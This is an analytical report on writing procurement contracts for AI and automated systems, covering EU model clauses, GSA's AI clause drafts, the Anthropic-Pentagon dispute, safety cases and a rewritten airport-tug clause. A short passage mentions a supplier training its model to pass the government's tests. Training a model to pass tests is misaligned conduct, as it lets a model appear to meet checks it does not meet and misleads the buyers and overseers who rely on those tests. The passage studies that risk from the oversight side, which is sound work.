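Annex G reads, in full, "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." In Annex H, the buyer describes the measures the supplier must take. The annex also states that the system should be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists some kinds of attack, such as tampering with the training data, but it contains no test or threshold.

The procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls Article 8 "an empty shell" for this reason. He finds the official commentary on it equally limited, and describes the guidance as a structured list of things to think about. In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, he had objected that the first version of the clauses copies the AI Act's requirements and so carries the Act's shortcomings into every contract that uses them.

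The drafters did not intend the template to be complete. For the 2023 version, the European Commission told public bodies to judge case by case whether the clauses were sufficient and proportionate, and to customise them to the purchase. According to the Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, the update comes with a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk and a commentary on adapting the clauses.

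The drafters are right not to print a number, because a single figure for benefit claims, X-rays and job applications would be wrong for most of them, and buyers would copy it anyway, as happened with the AS90's barrel life. But Sanchez-Graells is right that a buyer who needs a template is unlikely to know what to write in Annex G. Suppose the city writes "95 per cent accuracy", and 200 of its 10,000 claims are fraudulent. A program that never flags anything would meet the requirement, because it is right about the other 9,800 claims and so is 98 per cent accurate. The template could have warned about this without setting a figure.

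If the city leaves Annex G blank, Annex D partly fills the gap, because it requires the supplier to state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy it has tested and what the buyer can expect. The only figure in the contract documents may then come from the supplier's own description of its product. The Type 996 radar's specification may have had the same weakness.

### Buying before the law applies

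The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as welfare and hiring were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July delayed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). When the Commission proposed the delay in 2025, one of its main reasons was that the technical standards supporting the Act were not ready.

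A city that signs a four-year contract in late 2026 therefore has about a year in which the Act's high-risk duties don't yet bind the supplier. If the city wants risk management, logs or a way to override the system during that year, it has to require them in the contract. The delay makes the model clauses more useful to such a city, because they would otherwise repeat duties the Act already imposed.

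The unfinished standards are a bigger problem. A supplier that follows one of the Act's official standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, so it doesn't have to argue about what "appropriate" accuracy means. Without a finished standard, the two sides have to agree on a method themselves. The model clauses allow for this by requiring the supplier to record which technical specifications it applies, and what it does instead where the official standards don't cover a requirement. The city should read that record before it signs, because the clauses don't require the supplier to choose a demanding alternative.

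If a standard comes out halfway through the contract, the two sides also have to decide whether it applies. The supplier normally can't charge extra for complying with the clauses, so a careful supplier would either raise its price to cover the risk or insist that the contract name the standards that exist when it is signed.

### Three versions of an American clause

GSA published the first draft of its AI clause, 552.239-7001, in March 2026, a second in June, and the text now in use on 28 September. The clause took effect on 19 October, and GSA can also add it to existing contracts. GSA issued it as a deviation from its own regulation, so it applies even though formal rulemaking is still to come. In the table, the March column comes from GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The other two columns draw on Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic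 Safeguarding of Data* (2026), Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) and Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

| | March draft | June draft | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts under which a language model will process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data go directly into it or come out of it |
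| Planned changes | 30 days' notice before adding or materially changing a provider | 30 days' notice of a material change | 30 days' notice of a material change, such as replacing the model; 5 business days if the model's provider is withdrawing it |
| Incident reports, within 72 hours | Any confirmed or suspected security incident | Incidents affecting any firm that handles government data | Incidents affecting the model that may also affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data |
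| Models from other firms | The contractor is responsible for their providers' compliance | Four supply-chain roles, each with its own set of terms | The contractor remains responsible, and passes terms on to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Truth and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow listed principles | A duty to follow a revised list of principles | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |

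The change in scope probably affects the most firms. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) reads the March draft as covering a contractor that merely used AI in its work, so a roofing firm that wrote its invoices with a chatbot might have had to comply. The September text excludes a contractor's own back-office tools if the government neither receives nor uses them, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

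Contractors have remained responsible throughout for other firms' models. Many companies that sell AI to the government build their products on another firm's model, so they must warn the government about changes they may not know of until the developer announces them. The five-day rule for withdrawn models allows for this by counting the five days from the developer's notice. For all other changes, the contractor needs an agreement with the developer to get the information in time, and a small reseller may have little power to demand one.

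### "Any lawful Government purpose"

The March draft would have given the government a licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The clause would also have taken precedence over the supplier's policies and commercial terms. Many AI developers publish rules on what customers may do with their models, and the draft would have overridden those rules wherever they were stricter than the law.

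Under the same draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but this did not oblige anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A supplier can switch off a separate filter that blocks requests, but if the developer trained the model itself to decline them, ending those refusals often takes more training. The draft therefore prohibited some refusals without requiring the retraining that might be needed to end them.

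It is also unclear which policies are discretionary. For example, a developer might train its model never to help anyone grow a dangerous virus. Helping most customers do this could be part of a crime, but a government laboratory that develops vaccines may have a lawful reason to ask.

The draft also required the supplier to report any change that weakened the model's safety guardrails. Guardrails consist partly of refusals, so a supplier would have had to work out which refusals the government wanted to keep and which it wanted removed.

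In June, GSA limited the licence to the purposes and work defined in each contract or order, and to the model's commercially available features. The three changes to intellectual property terms that Mondaq identifies in the September text don't widen it again. The rights that Venable lists in the June licence match those in the March draft, except for the one that contained the ban on refusals. This suggests that GSA dropped the ban, though a law firm's summary is weak evidence. A supplier could also now argue that its model's usual refusals are part of the features it sells commercially.

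### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The March draft came out a week after a dispute over nearly the same phrase. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a contract with the Department of Defense and did not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded that the company permit "all lawful purposes", and after Anthropic refused, all federal agencies were ordered to stop using its technology (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026).

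Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a public statement in February 2026 that today's models are not reliable enough to control weapons without a human. He also argued that the law has not caught up with AI surveillance, which can, for example, assemble scattered public records into a picture of anyone's life. The department replied that it had no interest in either use. It objected to a company dictating how it makes operational decisions.

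If both sides are taken at their word, they disagreed about wording, not plans. The wording matters because it determines who settles the hard cases. "Fully autonomous" and "mass" both need interpreting, and a commander who depends on a model doesn't want its supplier to do that during an operation. "Lawful" needs interpreting too, but the department's own lawyers would do it. The phrase also works like a standard cited without a date. If the law changes after signing, the permitted uses change with it, and the supplier has agreed to them in advance.

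Neither version specifies how the model must perform. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was partly about reliability, so a test with a pass threshold might in principle have settled that part. Setting the threshold would be at least as hard as setting one for the freight-booking agent.

The department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. Both interim rulings concerned whether the government had acted lawfully towards the company, not which limits a supplier may put in a contract.

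### Safe data and safe behaviour

In June, GSA changed the clause's title from safeguarding AI systems to safeguarding data within them, and most of the September text fits the new title. It covers who owns government data, where contractors may store it, who may see it, and how contractors must delete it when the contract ends. It also bars contractors from training models on the data without permission. Older cloud storage contracts contain similar duties, and an inspector can check many of the new ones in the same way.

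Suppose an agency's chatbot wrongly tells a thousand veterans that they don't qualify for a benefit. Under the clause's incident rule, the contractor probably has nothing to report, because nobody has stolen, altered or lost any data. If a hacker copied the same thousand conversations, the contractor would have to report it within 72 hours. The contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it, but a wrong answer is a violation only if the contractor failed to make reasonable efforts.

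Four parts of the September text deal with behaviour, and the first is a duty on accuracy. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The duty covers how the contractor works, like the rules for software in IEC 61508, and it sets no error rate.

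MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* quotes a requirement for "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight, intervention and traceability. When a model works in several steps, as agents do, it must provide a summary of the steps it records, but it doesn't have to explain its internal reasoning. A supervisor could see from the summary that an agent had emailed a carrier and paid a surcharge, but she would learn of the payment in time to prevent it only if the agency had also arranged for somebody to approve payments.

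The contractor must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially weakens the model's guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. The contractor has to give notice but doesn't have to keep the guardrails as they were. The model can behave worse for up to a week before the agency hears of it. The contractor can't tell whether the guardrails have weakened unless it tested them before the change, and "materially" doesn't specify how large the drop must be.

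Finally, the government may run its own automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors", and may suspend its use at any time. The June version allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance issues. The current term is the strongest behavioural one in the clause because an agency can use it without defining safe behaviour or proving to a court that a chatbot gives reckless advice.

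But suspension only stops the harm; it doesn't repair the chatbot, and the agency loses the service in the meantime. If the agency terminates the contract for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25 per cent of the value of the affected order, which is $500,000 on a $2 million order.

Under the March draft, the government did not have to disclose the tests. Secrecy stops a supplier from training its model to pass, which is a real danger when a test consists of questions. But a supplier that can't see the tests can't price the requirement or tell whether it is about to fail. To address this, the June draft required the government to explain the basis for any finding that the contractor had broken the principles on truth and neutrality, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

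GSA can reasonably defend leaving out thresholds, because the clause has to suit both a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits and a tool that summarises medical records. Each agency must therefore add its own requirements when it places an order. But an official may see a long clause with "safeguarding" in its title and assume that it covers safety.

### What each side wanted

GSA wanted a clause that protects the public's data and still lets agencies adopt AI quickly, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's account of a July public session. After releasing the September text, the agency said it had cut duplicate reporting and made the clause more commercially workable.

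Suppliers mostly objected that the drafts departed from their standard commercial terms. CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, argued that this also worked against the administration's aim of using commercial AI. PSC (2026), which represents firms that provide services to the government, welcomed the narrower licence but called some of the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Such a developer may have no contract with the firm that sells its model to the government, and may not know about the sale. The software association BSA wanted the clause to apply mainly to companies that develop models, because firms that only build services on them probably could not comply. Nvidia proposed that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and in September GSA tied subcontractors' duties to whether they handle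 government data.

Critics outside the industry worried more about neutrality. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and the March draft prohibited models that favoured "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, was relieved when most of this disappeared. She thinks the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is, both technically and contractually.

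Some of them still worry about what remains. The government may test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doesn't know exactly what that means. She wants requirements that contractors and reasonably educated members of the public can understand. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the new text is much better, but that an official could still interpret "objectivity" in a way that puts political pressure on a supplier.

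The same concern applies to safety. Even a vague duty can have force, because if the buyer can suspend the contract at will, a supplier may follow whatever reading the buyer prefers, including one that no court would have accepted. The buyer's reading of "objectivity" could be political. With "safety", a cautious official could get a better product, while a hurried one could get a product that refuses fewer requests.

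### From the clause to the purchase

A buyer also has to put its rules on AI into the contract. The UK Ministry of Defence has had such rules since November 2024 in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. They cover AI throughout its life, from design and testing to use, and require clear human responsibility. But a Joint Service Publication is an instruction to the ministry's own staff, and it binds a supplier only as far as the contract does. A project team that needs test results or training records from the supplier therefore has to turn the relevant rules into clauses. The ministry had not written such clauses for the Chinook Mk3's flight software.

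Agencies could learn from one another which clauses work, but they often don't record which ones do. In a January 2026 report on AI acquisitions, GAO recommended that four federal agencies, including the Department of Defense and GSA, collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

Some purchases never involve a negotiated contract. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities and found that purchasing rules written long before AI largely determine which systems get a review and who conducts it. Cities also acquire AI by routes that avoid competitive bidding, such as small purchases, free trials, and new features in software they already use. When an update adds an AI assistant to a city's existing email program, for example, nobody issues a solicitation, so no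 official is asked to fill in an annex on accuracy. Nineteen interviews can't show how often cities acquire AI in these ways.

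## What can a buyer write when the property itself cannot be stated?

A buyer who can't define safe behaviour can still specify where the system may operate, whom the supplier must convince that it is safe, and what happens if that person later has doubts. Drafters have at least six tools for doing so, each suited to a different kind of omission. All six appear in some contract or regulation, but the evidence for them comes mostly from individual cases.

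### Limits on where and when the system works

An operational design domain specifies the conditions an automated system is designed for, such as places, weather, speeds and traffic. If the contract includes these limits, the supplier promises safe behaviour only within them. Abnormal conditions are handled by keeping the system out of them, so if nobody has tested the tug in snow, it stays in its bay when it snows. Limits also make the domain knowledge, K, short enough to write down and check. This is why SMIRK, the emergency-braking system for a simulated rural road, could have nearly complete requirements.

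Somebody or something has to notice when conditions change, though. A self-driving vehicle should recognise its own limits and have a strategy for when it might exceed them, according to the British government's draft safety principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). An airport could instead have a controller call the tugs in when fog approaches, but then it needs a controller on every shift.

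Some limits restrict the buyer far more than others. The Chinook Mk2's weight limit rarely got in the way, whereas the Mk3's flight restrictions made it useless for operations. Suppliers have a reason to propose narrow limits, because they are harder to blame for accidents outside them. If the apron is wet for 30 per cent of working hours and the supplier excludes wet concrete, the airport needs a full set of drivers for those hours, and the tugs save it much less than it expected. The contract should therefore also state the minimum share of working hours that the limits must allow.

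Limits can also describe a way of working that nobody follows. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* gives an example from the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. Crews used a hot-air duct throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning, although according to the aircraft's safety case they used it only when starting the engines. On 2 September 2006 the duct ignited escaped fuel aboard Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

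### A safety case that somebody else must accept

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "the tug does not injure loaders on this apron", and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Smaller claims might be that the tug detects a loader in time and that its brakes stop it within three metres. In their safety case templates for autonomous systems with machine learning, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) also use "side claims" to explain why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. A careful reader can check this explanation for omissions and object that the smaller claims are not enough if, for example, none covers a mechanic lying under a cart.

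Requiring a safety case can help when safety evidence is missing, as it was for the Chinook Mk3, because the supplier has to convince the buyer or an independent assessor before it gets paid. The buyer doesn't have to define safety, but it does have to decide when the supplier must convince it. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, says a project should have an adequate safety case before it moves to its next stage. For instance, engineers need confidence that a building's layout allows safe operation before anyone pours the concrete. A supplier that starts its safety case after finishing the design may produce what Tim Kelly of the University of York calls an "apologetic safety case", which makes excuses for the design because changing it would cost too much.

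### The Nimrod objection

The most serious criticism of safety cases comes from *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave. The Nimrod's safety case got basic facts wrong, and the Military Aviation Authority lists several of the errors.

| Subject | According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection where the fire broke out | Equipment to detect and suppress a fire | Neither |
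| Use of the hot-air duct | Only during engine start | Throughout flight |
| Insulation on the hot-air ducting | Enough to keep the surface cooler than the air inside | Gaps, worn areas and some bare sections |
| Leaks from fuel couplings | One in a million flying hours | About 30 a year across the fleet in 1988 |

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with a Ministry of Defence team, and the defence firm QinetiQ acted as independent adviser (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The Nimrod Review*). The aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, had no part in it, and few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that officials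 signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, with 40 per cent of the hazards still open.

The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave thought that safety cases in general tend to argue that a system is safe instead of examining why it might not be, which makes them "self-fulfilling prophesies". If an engineer's job is to support a claim, she will look for support and probably find some. An independent adviser doesn't necessarily help, since the Nimrod had one. A bad safety case can also be worse than none, because people who read that a fire-suppression system exists stop worrying about fire.

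Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the ministry keep them. He wanted to shorten them, give a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "Risk Cases". Under the new name, a case would claim that the risks are under control, rather than that the system is safe. He took this more modest claim from Kelly and his colleague John McDermid.

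He also wanted the armed forces or their regulator to write the cases themselves, which is harder for an airport that has never seen the tug's software. As a compromise, commercial aviation has the manufacturer, the maintenance firm and the airline each write the case for their own part. According to the Military Aviation Authority, this works because airlines operate in a stable, well-understood setting. The tug's supplier could similarly write the case for the machine and the airport the case for the apron, but somebody would have to check that the two were consistent. The mistake about the Nimrod's duct involved a mismatch of this kind, between how the manufacturer thought crews used the aircraft and how they actually used it.

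Another response, from Bloomfield and colleagues, is to ask the people who build a safety case to look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. For the tug, one defeater would be that the developers tested the detector only on people standing up. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) goes further and recommends building a counter-case, an argument for the opposite conclusion, to reduce confirmation bias.

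Under the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), developers have to refute each defeater (a reason to doubt the safety case), mitigate it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. If they can neither refute nor mitigate a serious defeater, the safety case fails. This is useful in a contract because the buyer can see a list of the risks it is accepting.

Looking for defeaters can become a formality too. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, the search can suffer from the confirmation bias it is supposed to correct. *Defeater Cards* (2026) also warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, presumably doubts included because they are easy to answer. A supplier that raises and answers 40 trivial doubts about its tug will look thorough. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording the reason for dismissing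 each defeater.

It is also unclear how much good safety cases do on average. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the method's value "poor", although all three work at York, where much of it originated. They point out that most other safety activities have the same problem, so it is more useful to ask whether safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed standards. That comparison is hard to make because firms rarely share their safety cases and no company will build the same system twice to test two methods.

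The Nimrod objection seems decisive against a buyer who treats a safety case as proof, but it has less force against one who treats the safety case as a list of statements to check. Somebody had to look at the Nimrod to find out whether it had fire suppression in the right place. If one in ten of the factual statements in a safety case is false, an assessor who checks 20 at random has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one error. A contract can require these checks, and they would cost far less than £400,000.

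### Rights to evidence, logs and tests

A buyer can also demand the supplier's test results and design records, the logs the system keeps while in use, and the right to run its own tests. Like a safety case, this addresses missing evidence, but it lets the buyer reach a conclusion without relying on the supplier's argument. For the Chinook Mk3, it would have meant access to the source code.

Logs also help with results that both sides can see but can't prove in court. If the tug drives too aggressively near people, its recorded speeds and distances are much better evidence than the dispatcher's memory. If logs raised the airport's chance of proving a breach from 50 to 90 per cent, every clause that depends on such proof would be worth 80 per cent more to the airport.

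Britain has put a similar right into law for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires companies to disclose safety data, with criminal penalties if they don't, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on safety*. Insurers also want access to this data because liability for a crash can depend on whether a person or the software was driving, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

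These rights are of little use if the buyer has nobody who can exercise them. ONR expects the owner of a safety case to have enough technical ability to understand and act on others' work, and an airport may have to hire people who can. The supplier may also lack the right to share material from other firms, such as the code inside a scanner. Logs contain only what the designers chose to record. If the tug's software fails to recognise a loader, he won't appear in a log of recognised objects, so the airport should also ask for access to the raw sensor data for at least a few weeks after each journey.

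### Trials before commitment

In a staged purchase, the buyer orders a few units, has ordinary staff work with them, and orders the rest only if satisfied. This is the best remedy for specifications that overlook how people will use the product. It may also reveal missing support and forgotten jobs. For example, after a week with driverless vehicles, somebody may notice that nobody is checking whether the container doors are shut, as the drivers used to do.

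Military purchases suggest that who tests a product, and under what conditions, matters as much as holding a trial. Trials of the Sea King with test pilots and of the army's RB44 truck with ten new vehicles did not reveal problems that later appeared in ordinary use. The law firm Gowling WLG advises public buyers of AI to run acceptance tests that reflect real use, which is sensible advice but not the result of a study.

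Whether a trial reveals a problem also depends on how long it runs and at what time of year. If a problem occurs at random about once every six months, a three-month trial has a 39 per cent chance of revealing it, and a twelve-month trial has an 86 per cent chance. If the problem occurs only in snow, a summer trial has no chance of revealing it.

A trial also exposes loaders to a machine that may be unsafe, so an operator should ride in the tug at first. The airport then has to log every time the operator intervenes, or a tug that needed help twice a day will appear to have a perfect record.

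Trials fail as a contract tool when the buyer can no longer reject the product. If an airport dismisses its drivers three months into a year-long trial of driverless tugs, it will approve the tugs at the end even if they perform poorly. The supplier knows this and may charge more for later vehicles, so the airport should agree on their price before the trial starts.

### "Careful and competent"

Sometimes a buyer can't define good performance but can point to somebody who performs well. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does this for self-driving vehicles. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer than they would otherwise be. A comparison like this lets a rule draw on a good driver's tacit knowledge without anyone having to write it down. It can also cover jobs the old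 system did that nobody thought to list.

The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so it is easier to meet. It is also easier to measure, because nobody seems to keep separate crash statistics for careful drivers. The Department for Transport cites research by the driverless-taxi company Waymo that found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. The department concludes that current vehicles appear to do better than an average driver, but notes that the results come from one company in another country.

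In June 2026 the department published ten draft principles. It proposed a standard "equivalent" to careful and competent drivers, though the Act would allow a higher one. It decided against a numerical target because Britain will have too few self-driving vehicles to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term, crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces' data are unreliable. Crash figures also become available only after the government has had to decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

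An airport would have the same difficulty. Suppose its human drivers injure somebody once in every 200,000 hours of driving, and its eight driverless tugs each run 4,000 hours a year. The airport would need almost 19 years without an injury to show with 95 per cent confidence that the tugs were safer than the drivers.

The department therefore prefers to judge behaviour, such as how a vehicle anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather. Two British agencies have already adapted the driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, defines its careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as an examiner. An airport could borrow this unusually precise definition because it already has examiners for its human drivers. It would have to write the definition into the contract,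 since the Act covers roads and other public places and probably doesn't apply to a closed apron.

The phrase is still disputed. Members of the public in the department's workshops supported it moderately but often found it ambiguous. The industry association techUK supports the standard in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* and asks for further guidance. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, object that one draft principle, under which vehicles should be "considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists, sounds weaker than the standard it is meant to explain. Some people who responded to the department thought the whole standard too low for machines that never get tired. Industry replied that nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government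 Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, and Parliament still has to approve the final text.

A driving test works partly because people are alike. The examiner doesn't check whether a candidate can recognise a man in a rain cape, because anyone who handles 40 minutes of traffic well almost certainly can. But a tug could drive well for 40 minutes and still miss the man. The airport can use the comparison to judge what the examiners see, but it needs other tests for the abilities that examiners take for granted in a person.

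### Duties after delivery

Some needs arise only after the contract is signed, and some faults appear only in use. The contract can require the supplier to monitor the system, report incidents, notify the buyer of changes and retest the system after them. It can also let the buyer suspend use. Existing AI clauses contain versions of most of these duties. The duties work best together, because notice of a new software version is of little use unless somebody tests it.

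Waymo's recall over chains and gates suggests that monitoring can find and correct a fault that earlier testing missed. But collecting the data isn't enough. By 2006, operational Nimrod aircraft were having about one fuel leak a fortnight, according to the Military Aviation Authority, yet the safety case still rated the risk as improbable. A contract could prevent this by making acceptance depend on the supplier's figures continuing to match the operating data. If the tug's safety case is based on one emergency stop per thousand journeys and the logs record five, the airport's acceptance should lapse until the supplier explains the difference.

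A duty to report near misses can also discourage reporting if the supplier pays a penalty for each one it reports. It is better to penalise late or missing reports and attach no penalty to honest ones.

Each duty needs a person to carry it out. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* describes an automated lorry that returns to its depot with mud on a sensor and is due out again at 5 a.m. The article raises the questions of who checks the sensor, whether cleaning it is enough, and who has the authority to keep the lorry at the depot. A contract that requires the supplier to "maintain all sensors" leaves these questions open.

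The right to suspend is the most powerful term on paper, but the bags still have to reach the aircraft. If the airport no longer has any drivers, suspending the tugs means cancelling flights, and the supplier knows the airport will hesitate. Canada's government was in a similar position when its Phoenix pay system failed, because it had already cut the pay advisers who could have done the work by hand. The airport should therefore spend some of the money the tugs save on keeping a few drivers and vehicles ready.

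### What suppliers object to

Suppliers have good reason to dislike open-ended duties such as "repeat any test the assessor requires", which are hard to price. Suppose a retest costs £20,000, the airport expects to ask for four, and the supplier fears 20. A cautious supplier will add £400,000 to its bid, and the airport will pay for 16 tests that never happen. A fixed fee per retest solves most of this problem. The airport pays the fee unless the tug fails or the supplier's own changes made the test necessary, in which case the supplier pays. This follows Gowling WLG's advice to match liability to practical control.

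Trade secrets are a harder problem, because test results and training data can reveal how a product works, and an airport that buys from one tug maker may later negotiate with its rival. An independent assessor who signs a confidentiality agreement can read the material and tell the airport only what it needs to know, but the airport has to trust the assessor, much as the ministry trusted QinetiQ. Records of what the tug did on the airport's apron are less sensitive than source code, so the airport should insist on receiving them directly.

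Demanding terms may also drive bidders away. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers of AI, warns that unrealistic expectations can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and it recommends short, clear contracts. Suppose each supplier's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between £2 million and £3 million. The lowest cost would average about £2.167 million among five suppliers and about £2.333 million among two. Losing three of five bidders would therefore add roughly £167,000 to the average lowest cost, before counting the extra profit that weaker competition allows.

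Some bidders who leave may have had the weakest safety evidence, and the airport is better off without them. Others may be small firms with a good product and no lawyers. To find out what its terms cost, the airport could publish them in draft and ask each bidder to price the expensive ones separately. It could then drop a duty that adds £300,000 to a bid and keep one that adds £5,000.

### The tug clause, rewritten

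The safety manager's requirement was that the tug "shall work safely around ground staff". The version below uses all six tools, with invented figures.

| Tool | Clause |
|---|---|
| Limits on use | 1. The tug shall drive itself only on the routes and in the weather listed in Schedule A, at no more than 15 km/h. Outside these limits it shall stop at the nearest safe place marked in the schedule, and never on a taxiway. The limits shall allow it to work for at least 90 per cent of the airport's operating hours. |
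| Safety case | 2. Before each stage in clause 4, the Supplier shall submit an argument, with evidence, that it has controlled the risks to people near the tug. The argument shall list its assumptions and known weaknesses. An assessor chosen by the Airport shall check at least 20 of its factual statements on site, consult loaders from every shift, and accept or reject it with reasons. |
| Evidence and access | 3. The Supplier shall keep raw sensor data for 30 days and all data on incidents for six years. It shall give the Airport these records on request, and the assessor any other safety evidence in confidence. Either may test any tug at a day's notice. |
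| Staged purchase | 4. The Airport shall first buy two tugs and use them for twelve months with its ordinary staff. It may then buy up to six more at the price in Schedule B, or none. |
| Comparison | 5. Near people, the tug shall drive at least as safely as a careful and competent driver with a permit for this apron. Two of the Airport's driving examiners shall judge this in situations they choose. |
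| Duties after delivery | 6. The Supplier shall report every contact or near miss with a person within 24 hours. It shall give 30 days' notice of any change to software or sensors, whoever makes it, and repeat the tests the assessor selects before the changed tug carries bags. The Airport may suspend the tugs at any time if it reasonably believes that people are at risk. |

This is longer than the original six words but still fits on a page. Clause 1 sets limits that anyone can check, and each of the other clauses names someone who has to do or decide something. The text still doesn't define "safely", and clause 5 uses the word again. The airport would also add the requirements it can state, such as a stopping distance on wet concrete.

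### Three events the drafter did not foresee

Suppose in the second year, the maker of the tug's scanners issues an update that filters out raindrops. It also filters out other small objects, including the arm of a mechanic reaching from under a cart. The problem should be found before anyone gets hurt, because Clause 6 covers changes "whoever makes" them. The supplier has to block automatic updates so that it can give 30 days' notice, and the assessor then selects the tests. She still has to think of testing an arm, though a change meant to hide small objects should suggest this test.

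That winter, the airport gives its loaders new dark coats with reflective strips. The tug's software hasn't encountered this clothing before and sometimes fails to recognise the people wearing it. Clause 6 doesn't require notice this time, because the airport changed the coats and the tug stayed the same. The clause's rule on near misses doesn't help either, because the supplier relies on the tug to report them and the tug didn't detect the loader. If the loader complains, the raw data under clause 3 will show what happened, and the airport can suspend the tugs. If he doesn't, nothing in the draft will reveal the problem before someone is injured, unless the assessor or the examiners happen to repeat their tests.

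In the third year, a fire alarm sends 200 passengers from the terminal onto the apron. All eight tugs detect people and stop, as they should, but two block the fire engines. The crowd is not weather or a route, so clause 1 doesn't apply, and the tugs couldn't get through it to a safe place anyway. A careful driver would have seen the fire engines coming and edged out of the way, so the supplier has probably breached clause 5. That may help the airport in court a year later, but neither clause 5 nor suspending the tugs gets them out of the fire engines' way.

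The airport could repair the draft by adding two sentences. The first would commit the airport to telling the supplier before it changes anything on the safety case's list of assumptions, and to passing on near misses that its staff report. The second would require the supplier to fit a release that lets any trained worker push or steer a stopped tug out of the way. The department's draft principles include one on interacting safely with emergency services, so a drafter who had read them might have thought of the fire engines.

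These events are a weak test, because someone who writes both the clauses and the events is unlikely to think of an event the clauses miss. Before it signs, the airport should show the draft to a loader, a firefighter and a night-shift mechanic, and ask each of them how the tug could hurt somebody while still meeting the contract.
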